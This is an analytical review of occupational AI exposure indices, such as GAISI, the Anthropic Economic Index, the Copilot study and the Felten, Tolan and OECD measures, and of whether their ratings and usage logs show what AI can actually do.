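The developers of a British measure, the Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI), tried to show that ratings match what AI can do. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) started from surveys in which workers rate how important up to 44 activities are in their own jobs, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each activity in each of 25 occupational groups, and repeated all 1,100 ratings until it had five of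 each.

The rubric is adapted from the one from 2023. A task counts as exposed if AI would save at least 25% of the time, down from 50%, and the saving must come on top of what existing software provides. The team concedes that any threshold is arbitrary. Gemini also gave a probability for each of the four labels instead of choosing one, because an activity as broad as solving problems has some parts that suit AI and others that don't. The team calculated each job's score as in beta, using the worker's own importance ratings as weights.

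The average British job had 26% of its activities directly exposed and another 27% exposed through software or images, which gives a score of about 0.40. Only 13% of jobs scored above 0.5. Henseke and colleagues calculate that if AI saves exactly 25% of the time spent on each exposed activity, the average job would take 6% less time with chatbots alone and 13% less with all the added software. These savings are far smaller than a reader might expect on hearing that half of all activities are exposed.

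The index is highly reliable in the sense that repeating the exercise gives the same result. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's single ratings scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and averages of five scored about 0.99. But this was one model answering the same prompt five times, with a setting that keeps its answers from varying much. Ratings that were consistently too high would also score well on this measure.

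Changing the rater or the prompt was a harder test. With GPT-4o as the rater, or with shorter prompts for a newer Gemini model, the average score ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, and the ranking stayed close to the original. With the 2023 rubric, however, the average rose to 0.54, even though that rubric's stricter threshold should on its own have lowered it. Henseke and colleagues suspect that the rubric's all-or-nothing labels and lack of detail about each occupation raise measured exposure. Switching to this rubric changed the average more than doubling the required time saving did.

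The paper also reports "strong alignment with AI capabilities", based on four kinds of evidence. The team coded Gemini's explanations for its ratings and found that features such as text generation, or the need for a human, explained 60% of the variation in scores. This shows that Gemini's scores are consistent with its explanations, but not that the explanations are correct. GAISI also correlates at 0.83 with an older index of AI exposure, but the team thinks Gemini had probably learned from published indices in training. A comparison with 630 groups of Claude conversations is more independent, because Anthropic released them after Gemini's training data ended. Direct exposure was higher in jobs whose activities featured more often in the conversations, while exposure through software did not show this link. However, Gemini also matched the conversations to the activities.

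The fourth kind of evidence is workers' own reports of using AI. GAISI scores a randomly chosen AI user above a randomly chosen non-user about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted use better than the older indices tested. This is good evidence for its ranking of jobs. None of the four comparisons had an AI system attempt the activities, so they show agreement with Gemini's account of AI and with people's use of it.

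Two of the team's own checks show that reported use reveals little about the level. In the first, the integration weight that best predicted use was 0.24, not 0.5, but the two weights predicted it about equally well. With the lower weight, the average score would be about 0.32 instead of 0.40.

The second check dealt with work that the survey misses, since its activities cover only about a third of working hours. When the team assumed that AI could help with none of the remaining hours, the index predicted use almost as well as before, at 71%, a difference small enough to be chance. By a rough calculation, that assumption cuts the average score from 0.40 to 0.13. Henseke and colleagues are reasonably reassured that the list of activities is adequate for telling exposed jobs from unexposed ones. But the same data on use are then compatible with average scores that differ by a factor of three.

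### Judgement in place of a test

All these ratings are open to the objection that no model attempted the tasks. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* describes the beta score as "not a record of workers completing tasks with AI". Defenders can accept this and reply that expert judgement is legitimate evidence where tests are missing. An experienced editor can tell, without setting a test, which stories a new reporter could handle. The ILO similarly calls exposure measures "informed assessments".

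Expert judgement is most useful where raters have seen AI succeed and fail at similar work. By early 2023, people who had worked with language models had seen plenty of their writing, summaries and code, so a judgement that a chat window would halve the time for such tasks deserves some weight. Few of them had seen a model help an allergist prescribe, and none had seen the added software that some ratings assumed, because it did not yet exist. By GPT-4's labels, three-quarters of the tasks with any exposure depended on added software or image abilities. Expert judgement therefore supports alpha, which counts the chat window alone, much more strongly than it supports beta or zeta.

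Experts have also been wrong about AI before. The ILO notes that the experts behind Frey and Osborne's scores assumed AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work, an assumption that generative AI disproved. GAISI correlates at −0.62 with those scores, so British jobs that rank high on one measure tend to rank low on the other. The earlier experts had the harder task of predicting future technology, whereas someone rating an existing chatbot only has to judge what it can do now. But a rater who also considers software that might be built on the chatbot is again making a prediction.

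The reply also applies only where tests are missing. Mouchel and colleagues argue that an exposure score measures something nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to show that it is valid. They could test an AI system on a few hundred of the 19,000 tasks, compare the results with the ratings, and use the comparison to correct the ratings of the rest. Without that step, the ratings are a reasonable guide to which kinds of task AI does better, but the 2023 estimates that 47% or 56% of all tasks are exposed are not as well supported.

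## The case for observed use as evidence of capability

Someone who brings a task to a chatbot has the actual files, a deadline, and a boss or customer who will notice a bad result, whereas a rater has to imagine them. If the output is useless, that person loses a few minutes, perhaps tries once more, and goes back to working without AI. Sustained use is therefore a sign that the AI helps, and it doesn't depend on a rater's guess from a task statement.

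Use can also expose abilities that raters missed. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, scored occupations from conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Their scores largely agree with the 2023 ratings (the correlation across occupations is 0.73), but suggest that the raters underestimated how relevant language models are to proofreaders and software developers.

The evidence is stronger still when a company connects its own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). Someone had to build that software, and the company pays for the requests it sends. The company is unlikely to keep paying for requests on a task the model doesn't help with.

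The argument's weak point is its assumption that use is sustained. Anthropic's published figures count conversations, not people, so a hundred conversations about a task could come from a few regular users or from a hundred people who each tried it once and gave up. Failed one-time attempts are not a plausible explanation for the figures on a task as common as fixing software errors, but they may be for a task with barely enough records to count.

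### How logs become scores

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and datasets on how people use Claude. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), draws on a sample of a million conversations from the consumer service Claude.ai and a million records from the API, all from one week in November 2025. Software turns each conversation and each O\*NET task statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns the conversation to the nearest task. The Claude.ai conversations matched more than 3,000 tasks, but ten of them accounted for 24% of the sample.

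The simplest score is coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the data. Appel and colleagues pooled their reports and found that 49% of jobs had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in earlier work. Some of that rise may come from the pooling, since including another report can only add tasks to the list. A larger sample can also raise coverage. The team usually ignores tasks with fewer than 15 conversations. If it had kept that minimum when it moved from 100,000 conversations to a million, many more tasks would have qualified, and its estimate of how much AI could add to annual productivity growth would have risen from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points. The team raised the minimum to prevent this.

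Matching also introduces errors. A conversation that matches a teacher's task may come from a parent, and Claude classified only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations as work. *Who Uses AI?* reports that Alexander Bick and colleagues compared chat logs with a survey of workers. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations matched the task of editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use in the chat data, compared with 19% in the survey. Matching apparently assigns some conversations to generic task statements when they belong elsewhere.

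Tomlinson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using broader categories. They took about 100,000 American conversations with Copilot from January to September 2024, and had GPT-4o match each one to any number of O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which apply across occupations. They also separated what the user was trying to do from what Copilot did. If a cook asks how to scale up a recipe, for example, the user's goal is preparing food, while Copilot's action is explaining or calculating. An occupation's score is a sum over its activities:

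score = Σ u × c × s × w

Here u is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. The completion rate, c, is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished what the user asked for. The scope, s, is the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight, w, is the activity's importance to the occupation. The team calculated the score once for goals and once for actions, then averaged the two.

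If Copilot completes 80% of conversations about an activity and shows at least moderate scope in half of them, the activity counts for 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of its weight. If the activity's share of use falls below 0.05%, it counts for nothing, even if Copilot completes every conversation perfectly. Tomlinson and colleagues chose this cutoff to minimise the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered, not to measure ability. They warn that the absolute scores depend strongly on the cutoff and that comparisons between occupations are more meaningful. The scores are therefore evidence of AI's relative strengths across kinds of work, but weak evidence of its overall level of capability.

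The scores are a poor guide to the trend as well. The average score rose over the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities. Completion rose less and scope hardly changed. The team thinks the wider range probably came from new users, because another analysis of the same period found that individual users' activities became less varied. A score can evidently rise because new people start using the AI, even if the AI itself changes little.

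### How often Claude succeeds

Appel and colleagues not only counted conversations but also estimated how often Claude did the task well. They estimated that Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai and 49% of API records. On Claude.ai, it succeeded at an estimated 78% of requests for help with everyday personal matters and 61% of requests to develop or debug software.

In all these cases, Claude read each transcript and judged whether the AI had completed the task. The researchers compared its verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts in which users had given feedback, and they checked the API version on internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real traffic. They describe the results as directionally accurate, meaning accurate enough to tell a higher success rate from a lower one but not to give exact rates.

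The completion rates in the Copilot study, also assigned by a language model, correlated above 0.75 with the share of users who clicked thumbs up, so they are informative about whole activities. The model's judgements of individual conversations seem less reliable. When researchers later tried the same method on a separate collection of chats, the model's agreement with human judges was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed with one another at only 0.25. Completion is hard to judge from a transcript because it often doesn't show whether a letter brought in a donation or code still worked the next morning.

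The gap between 67% for Claude.ai and 49% for the API is also hard to interpret. A Claude.ai transcript can contain a whole conversation, in which the user explains, complains and tries again, while an API record contains one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. The API figure may be lower partly because the work was harder or more automated, but it may also be lower because the judge saw only one step of a task and could not tell how it ended.

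Appel and colleagues then compared success with task length, using Claude's estimates of how long each task would take a person without AI. For API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined so gradually that the team had to extrapolate to find the 50% point, at about 19 hours. Even if the 19-hour figure is right, it describes Claude working with a person who splits the job into pieces and corrects mistakes, so it is closer to a measure of usefulness than of what Claude could do alone. Both figures predate Claude Opus 4.5, so they are out of date as estimates of current models.

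The main difficulty, as the team explains, is that users choose the tasks. A benchmark such as the one from the research group METR gives every model the same fixed set. People who expect Claude to fail at something may never ask, which makes the success rate in the logs too high as an estimate for all tasks of that kind. A better model can even lower the rate, because people give it harder work. The figures below are invented.

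| | Success on easy versions | Success on hard versions | Share of requests that are hard | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 20% | 10% | 83% |
| Newer model | 95% | 50% | 50% | 72.5% |

The newer model is better at both versions of the task, yet its success rate in the logs is more than ten points lower.

### Inside Anthropic's observed exposure measure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, designed Anthropic's observed exposure measure to indicate which jobs AI might displace. That purpose explains some choices that would be odd in a measure of ability. As Mouchel and colleagues set it out, the coverage of a task is the product of three numbers:

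coverage = usage gate × rating filter × automation factor

The gate is 1 if a task has at least 100 work-related records, about 0.0025% of traffic, and 0 otherwise. The filter is likewise 1 or 0, depending on whether the task's 2023 score is at least 0.5. The automation factor runs from 0.5, when people work through the task with Claude, to 1, when they hand it over completely. An occupation's score is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of the time each one takes.

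Suppose museums across the country use Claude to do the membership officer's work, including guiding visitors round exhibitions by voice. The raters gave the task of guiding visitors a 0, because in 2023 it required a person.

| Task and how museums use Claude | Records | 2023 score | Automation factor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal letters, which Claude writes alone | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
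| Renewal letters, which the officer revises with Claude | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Summaries of past letters, which Claude writes alone | 99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Guiding visitors, which Claude does alone | 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the measure's most serious defect for estimating capability. The measure can support a rating that AI could help with a task, but it can never correct a mistaken rating that AI could not, because the filter discards the roughly 3% of recorded Claude use that fell on tasks rated 0.

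The filter does remove some matching errors. For example, a gardener's question to Claude about when to prune a pear tree may be matched with the task of pruning trees, even though Claude does no pruning. But the filter also removes evidence of real abilities that the raters failed to foresee. A researcher who wanted to learn about ability would do better to drop the filter and inspect the surprising matches by hand.

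The automation factor creates a different problem, because it depends on how people like to work. On Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Such a shift lowers observed exposure without showing that Claude has become less capable. The factor also gives less weight to difficult work that an expert and Claude do through back-and-forth than to routine work that Claude does alone.

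### Two readings of the gap

Anthropic's chart shows a gap between the 2023 ratings and observed exposure, which are 94% and 33% for computer and mathematical occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude from this gap that AI is "far from reaching its theoretical capability". They expect coverage to grow as models improve and adoption spreads.

Part of the gap comes from how the two figures are calculated. The automation factor lies between 0.5 and 1, so coverage of 33% means that tasks with enough recorded use take up between 33% and 66% of working time. Tasks that pass the rating filter take up at least 94%, because tasks scored 0.5 also pass. At least 28% of working time therefore goes to tasks that the raters considered feasible but that people rarely or never brought to Claude.

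Angelo, in Fortune, takes the chart to show that adoption lags behind what AI can do. The chart also fits the explanation that the raters were too generous and people don't use Claude for the remaining tasks because it doesn't help enough. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves include the models' limits among the possible reasons for low use.

Mouchel and colleagues suspect that the 2023 ratings overstate exposure for general paediatricians, whose score is 48%. They also suspect that Claude's logs understate exposure for lawyers, because the profession relies on specialised legal services that Anthropic's data do not cover. The data also omit programmers who use another company's model. The ratings were based on GPT-4, but the logs date from the second half of 2025, so even if the raters had been exactly right, the gap between ratings and logs would not show how far adoption lagged behind the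 AI of that time.

In a later survey, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 users' answers to their usage in May and June. Averaged by occupation, the answers tended to be higher than observed exposure and lower than the 2023 ratings. The logs may therefore miss some of what AI can do, and the raters may have overestimated it.

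The first conclusion is reasonable, although the respondents use AI more than most people and may have a higher opinion of it. The second does not follow, because the survey used a stricter standard than the rubric. A task on which AI saves 60% of the time counts as exposed in the ratings, but a worker who still does the remaining 40% would not report that AI can do it alone. Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year, perhaps because they do harder work or notice more of the AI's mistakes.

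### Whose use the logs record

The main objection to inferring capability from usage logs is that they also reflect who uses the platform. In *Who Uses AI?*, Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut argue that any score built from a platform's conversations mixes how applicable AI is to an occupation's tasks with how many of that platform's users bring it such tasks. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment.

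Yin and Ogut express the imbalance as a ratio of conversation share to employment share, which for consumer conversations is about 9.4 in computing and 0.08 in food preparation. Suppose Claude were equally useful for a computing task and a kitchen task, such as planning the week's orders, and that each would produce 500 records if Claude's users mirrored the workforce. At those ratios, the computing task would produce about 4,700 records and the kitchen task about 40. Only the computing task would meet a threshold of 100 records, and a reader of the scores would conclude that AI can help programmers but not cooks.

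Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of exposure measure affects employment estimates. They used census survey data on American workers from 2015 to 2024, with 13.1 million yearly observations, and estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations, using ten exposure measures from Claude and Copilot data in turn. All ten estimates were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the size of the smallest. They then rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure separately from consumer and enterprise conversations. In each of the three data releases that allowed the comparison, the consumer version gave a negative estimate and the enterprise version a positive one.

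The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the enterprise estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yin and Ogut attribute it to the different mix of occupations in the two channels. Differences in how people use the channels may also contribute, since Appel and colleagues found that API users delegate whole tasks twice as often and that far more of their use is for work. But both channels ran on the same family of models, so AI capability does not explain why the results differed. A measure that changes this much while the AI stays the same cannot reflect capability alone.

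Yin and Ogut also reweighted the scores, dividing each occupation's score by its ratio so that it reflects the occupation's share of the workforce. With Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, the estimated fall in employment for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure shrank from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points, a 93% reduction. With the Copilot measure, it shrank from 0.191 to 0.110 points, a 42% reduction. These percentages are changes in the estimated effect of AI on employment, not measures of any overstatement of AI's abilities in the logs.

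Massenkoff and McCrory found that occupations with higher observed exposure have slightly weaker official growth projections, and they took this as some validation of the measure. Reweighting cut that association by 45%. When Yin and Ogut replaced the measure with raw data from other platforms, higher scores went with slower projected growth in the Copilot data but faster projected growth in the ChatGPT data. Agreement with a forecast would be weak evidence about AI's abilities even if it were consistent, and it is weaker because the direction of the association depends on which chatbot's data is used.

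The objection applies more to some measures than to others. Yin and Ogut's rebuilt version weights the 2023 ratings by conversation shares, so every additional programmer affects it. In Mouchel and colleagues' formula, a task's records beyond the 100th add nothing. Such a cutoff reduces the influence of heavy users, which is also how Tomlinson and colleagues defend theirs. But it can still exclude tasks whose workers are rare on the platform, as the kitchen example shows.

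Reweighting also does not make the logs a better measure of ability. Before reweighting, statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the list. Cashiers rank high largely because the United States has so many of them, which matters for a retraining budget but is not evidence of what AI can do. Programmers are probably overrepresented among Claude's users partly because Claude is good at programming. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that usefulness helps determine who joins a platform, and they find that overrepresented occupations also report more AI use at work in an independent survey. Reweighting therefore removes some evidence of ability along with the bias.

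The causes of changes over time are just as hard to separate. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, about 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut think changes in the user base are the more natural explanation, since Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code and changed its prices in that period. But the models also advanced from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, and researchers can't tell from the logs alone how much of the movement came from each cause.

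### Why use and non-use are unequal evidence

A platform's users are not a representative sample of workers. This weakens the case for treating absence of use as evidence that AI can't do a task much more than it weakens the case for treating use as evidence that it can. If programmers use Claude heavily to fix software errors, a shortage of cooks in the data is a reason not to draw conclusions about cooks, but it gives no reason to doubt that Claude helps programmers.

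Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose that AI is useful for half of a group of tasks. Because of cost, habit, employers' rules and the makeup of the user base, only 30% of the useful tasks show substantial use in one company's logs. Another 2% of the tasks for which AI isn't useful also show substantial use, because of matching errors and fads. If a task shows substantial use, there is then a 94% chance that AI is useful for it. If it doesn't, the chance is still 42%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

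Observed use shows that an AI system is useful, but a system can be useful while falling well short of being able to do the task. The Copilot study found that the AI could assist with a broader part of users' work than it could perform directly. A firm may also find a model worth paying for even if it fails half the time, as long as its failures are easy to spot. People sometimes keep using a tool whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

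A lack of recorded use is stronger evidence that AI isn't useful for a task when people in that field have had ample opportunity to use it. If 90% of the tasks for which AI is useful in some field showed up in the logs, and the other numbers stayed the same, a task without recorded use would have only a 9% chance of being one for which AI is useful. Computing comes closest to this, since its workers are so heavily overrepresented among Claude's users. The unused part of the 94% is therefore more reason to doubt AI's capability there than it would be in a pharmacy or a kitchen. However, one would first have to rule out that programmers do that work with another company's model or a product outside the sample. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work has moved to long-running agents such as Claude Code.

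## The case against: capability is an input to the scores

Usage logs at least start from something people did with AI. Most other exposure measures start from a belief or a measurement about what AI can do, and use a description of jobs to spread it over the labour market. Anyone who reads AI's capability off the finished score therefore gets back what the researchers put in, together with any errors they added on the way. This is the circularity argument, and one line captures it:

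score = F(C, M, J)

C is the information about AI, J is the description of jobs, and M is the mapping that connects the two. A database of jobs such as O\*NET contains next to nothing about AI, so unless M contains information about AI, the score can't contain more of it than C does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that no calculation on a set of data can add to the information the data contain about their source.

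How much force the argument has depends on what C is, and the best-known measures differ a good deal in this.

### Ten applications and 52 abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built their index from ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games such as chess. They took the list from a project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights non-profit, that tracked progress in AI. O\*NET describes every occupation by 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The team surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and used their answers to calculate how related each application is to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

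Write xᵢⱼ for the relatedness of application i to ability j. The exposure of an ability is the sum over the ten applications, and the exposure of occupation k is a weighted average over its abilities:

Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L is the prevalence of the ability in the occupation and I is its importance, both from O\*NET. Suppose the museum's membership officer needs only two abilities, written expression and stamina. Written expression has an exposure of 7 and a weight (L × I) of 0.6, and stamina has an exposure of 2 and a weight of 0.2. The officer's score is then (7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 0.8, or 5.75.

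Neither formula has a term for how well AI performs. Progress data determined which applications were listed but do not enter the formulas, although an earlier version of the index, from 2018, did use them. If image recognition systems made half as many mistakes, no x would have to change. C here is little more than a list of ten applications in which AI was improving, and the scores depend mostly on M, the crowd's sense of which abilities those applications resemble. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that such general perceptions may oversimplify what jobs require.

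With 774 occupations and only 52 abilities, a reader who has O\*NET's weights could in principle run the calculation backwards and recover every Aⱼ, up to a change of scale. The recovered values would be a summary of the crowd's answers, which Felten and colleagues had already posted online.

The scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with AI. Before Felten and colleagues divided each occupation's score by the sum of its weights, surgeons had the third-highest exposure of all occupations, because surgery draws on so many abilities. After the division, surgeons ranked 387th, slightly below average, while physicists fell only from fourth to 61st. The division is sensible if the aim is to compare jobs, but it changed the rankings without any change in what AI can do. However, the researchers present the index as a measure of relative exposure, and they take no position on whether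 AI replaces the abilities or assists them.

### Benchmarks without their scores

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, built their index from 328 benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. They counted how many documents in an archive of AI news and research mentioned each benchmark, and used no test results because they judged that scores on such different tests were not comparable.

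Fourteen cognitive abilities, such as visual processing, planning, and comprehension, connect the benchmarks to work. AI researchers marked which abilities each benchmark requires. Six annotators from several disciplines did the same for 59 work tasks, where an ability counted if at least two annotators chose it. An occupation's score is Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ, where wⱼ is the relative weight of ability j in the occupation and aⱼ is that ability's share of research activity.

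Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that research activity is a doubtful proxy for capability. They note that researchers pay less attention to problems they have already solved, so activity can fall because AI has succeeded. Between 2008 and 2018, the shares of research activity for comprehension, planning and quantitative reasoning fell slightly, while the share for visual processing rose. Those shares would have been a poor guide to GPT-4's strengths.

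Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, do use benchmark results. For each of 383 benchmarks and each year from 2023 to 2025, they took the best score by any of a company's models and averaged these scores across companies. They then matched benchmarks to O\*NET's abilities, skills and fields of knowledge by comparing the wording of their descriptions. Because C is a real measurement of AI here, the circularity is easiest to see. All the index's information about AI comes from the benchmark scores, and matching by wording can only make that information less accurate, since a test whose description resembles "deductive reasoning" may not test what a judge or an engineer does under that name.

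### A rubric, patents and levels of capability

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, measured "suitability for machine learning". Crowd workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with 23 statements about each of 2,069 O\*NET work activities. The statements describe features thought to make a task learnable by a machine, for instance that large digital data sets of inputs and correct outputs exist or could exist. The average occupation scored 3.47, with massage therapists lowest at 2.78 and concierges and mechanical drafters highest at 3.9. The capability input to these scores is therefore a theory of machine learning as it stood around 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that researchers will have to update the rubric as machine learning advances, which concedes that someone must first find out what the new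 systems can do and write it into the statements.

Michael Webb, then at Stanford, scored occupations without using raters. He extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents and looked for the same pairs in job descriptions. A pair such as "diagnose disease" would raise the score of occupations whose tasks include it. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* praises the method for showing in precise, objective terms "what AI can or may soon be capable of". The matching may well be objective, but a patent shows that someone thought an invention worth protecting, not how often it works. The phrase "can or may soon" also combines present capability with possible future capability, which anyone interested in current capability needs to separate.

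*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses AI capability as an input most explicitly. It draws on indicators that rate AI's progress towards human equivalence on five-level scales. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the nine domains cover thinking (problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, and knowledge and memory), dealing with people (language and social interaction) and acting in the physical world (vision, handling objects, and robotics). The measure compares the level an occupation requires with the level AI has reached, and a small shortfall, or "capability gap", means high exposure.

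The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives a tentative example from teaching. Adapting lessons to students' varying needs requires level 5 in both language and social interaction, and level 4 in problem-solving. An AI system at level 3 in all three would fall two levels short in language and social interaction and one level short in problem-solving.

AI's levels come from evaluations and expert opinion, and in 2025 the OECD placed current systems between levels 2 and 3. Any error in that judgement changes the gap for every occupation that requires more capability than AI has. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the gap is 0.8 for office and administrative work and 6.4 for community and social services. It adds that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, exposure would spread from clerical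 jobs to computing, business and finance. Correcting the current level upward by one would change the map just as much, whether the experts had set it too low or models had improved since. The map therefore can't establish AI's current level, because one must already know that level to trust the map.

### Scores with no level in them

Felten and colleagues finish by standardising their index. They subtract the average from each occupation's score and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the membership officer's score of 5.75 becomes 1.5.

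If the crowd had rated every application 10% more related to every ability, the officer's raw score would be 6.325, the average 5.5 and the standard deviation 0.55. The standardised score would still be (6.325 − 5.5) / 0.55 = 1.5. Adding the same amount to every score would make no difference either. Standardising therefore removes anything that raises all jobs together, including a rise in the overall level of AI. The average job scores 0 whether AI can do nearly all of its work or none. Percentiles discard even more because they keep only the order of the occupations, so a tenth of occupations would be in the top tenth for exposure in any year, including 1950.

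The index by Tolan and colleagues loses the level even earlier. Its measures of research activity are shares that add up to one, so doubling research in every field would leave all 14 scores unchanged. Tolan and colleagues say that the final score is not a percentage and supports only a ranking. The 3.47 from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is on a fixed scale, but that scale measures agreement with statements, and no point on it corresponds to a success rate. Only the OECD's gap keeps a level, because its zero has a meaning, and the OECD's experts supplied that level.

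### AI exposure or office work?

A ranking could still show which kinds of work AI does better. But Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, objects that two leading scores mostly reflect how cognitive a job is. They may therefore lack construct validity, because they may measure something that only correlates with AI exposure.

Rai compared three scores across 773 occupations. The index by Felten and colleagues correlates at 0.85 with a measure of the cognitive abilities that jobs require and at −0.91 with a measure of the manual ones. GPT-4's 2023 ratings correlate with the same measures at 0.70 and −0.83, and with the index at 0.86. Both scores are only weakly related to how routine a job is (−0.33 and −0.30), so they track cognitive content rather than the routine work that earlier computers took over. Jobs with higher scores also tend to pay more, but among jobs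 with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores tend to pay less.

Webb's patent score, by contrast, has a correlation of 0.13 with cognitive content, and of 0.03 and −0.03 with the other two scores. Rai concludes that the problem comes from building scores on people's or language models' judgements, but adds that this comparison does not test whether the patent measure is itself valid. This caveat matters because a column of random numbers would also be unrelated to cognitive content.

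Rai's short, single-author note covers three scores. The 0.85 correlation is partly built in, because Felten and colleagues average O\*NET abilities, most of the highly exposed ones are cognitive, and an index of cognitive abilities averages the same data. The 0.70 correlation for GPT-4's ratings is stronger evidence, because those ratings began with task statements. The two scores also contain other information, since Rai's correlations imply that they would still correlate at about 0.70 among jobs with equal cognitive content and at about 0.45 among jobs with equal manual content.

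A high correlation with cognitive work is what a valid measure would show if AI really is best at such work. Felten and colleagues report the pattern themselves and count it in their favour. They give the example of surgeons and slaughterers, who both need steady hands. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterers at the 2nd, because surgeons must also reason about problems. As with the usage data, however, asking only whether a job involves a computer could produce much the same order, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI is good at, even if they are right.

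It is harder to explain away Rai's finding that a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation across the ten applications behind the index by Felten and colleagues. Occupations rank in nearly the same order for chess programs as for translation systems, even though the two have very different strengths. Felten and colleagues found that leaving out some of the applications hardly changes the index, and they took this as a sign of robustness. But the index would also hardly change if the crowd had given essentially the same answers for all ten applications.

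### Knowledge that no test has recorded

Defenders can reply that the circularity argument assumes that C is already on record. In rated exposure it often isn't, since raters who had worked with language models could draw on experience that no benchmark contained. These raters judged C and M together, so their scores are new evidence. The charge of circularity therefore largely fails against the ratings of 2023. There is still serious doubt about whether the raters were right, since Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold between three language models applying the same rubric.

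The reply is weaker for the index by Felten and colleagues. They obtained a consistent matrix when they kept only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering. If the ratings had drawn on special knowledge of AI, respondents with technical degrees would probably have answered differently. Mouchel and colleagues give their raters retrieved evidence about current AI along with each task. This improves C but also records it, so a reader interested in capability can consult it directly.

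Another defence is that the mapping is meant to make capability ratings easier to understand, not to provide new information about the system. A finance ministry can make more use of "about what a billing clerk needs" than of "level 3 in language". Tolan and colleagues also suggest using the mapping in reverse, by starting from an occupation with low exposure and looking up which benchmarks would need more research before AI could affect it. These are good reasons to build such indices, but both uses rely on capability estimates from elsewhere.

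A mapping does produce testable predictions. For example, billing clerks have a gap at or near zero, which implies that current AI can do most of what the job requires. That prediction might be wrong, because an AI system can have each ability separately and still be unable to combine them. Tolan and colleagues similarly point out that systems that excel at language or at perception aren't easily combined in one agent. If an AI system did the clerk's work well in a trial, however, the trial would be the evidence of capability, and the index would have helped the researchers choose what to test.

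### Which inputs are independent

Agreement between measures would be some evidence that they are accurate if their inputs were independent. The measures look varied enough to have independent inputs.

| Measure | Information about AI | Link to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Ten applications with recorded progress | Crowd ratings of relatedness |
| Tolan and colleagues | Documents that mention 328 benchmarks | Researchers' annotations |
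| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | A theory of which tasks machines can learn | Crowd ratings of work activities |
| Webb | Text of AI patents | Matching word pairs |
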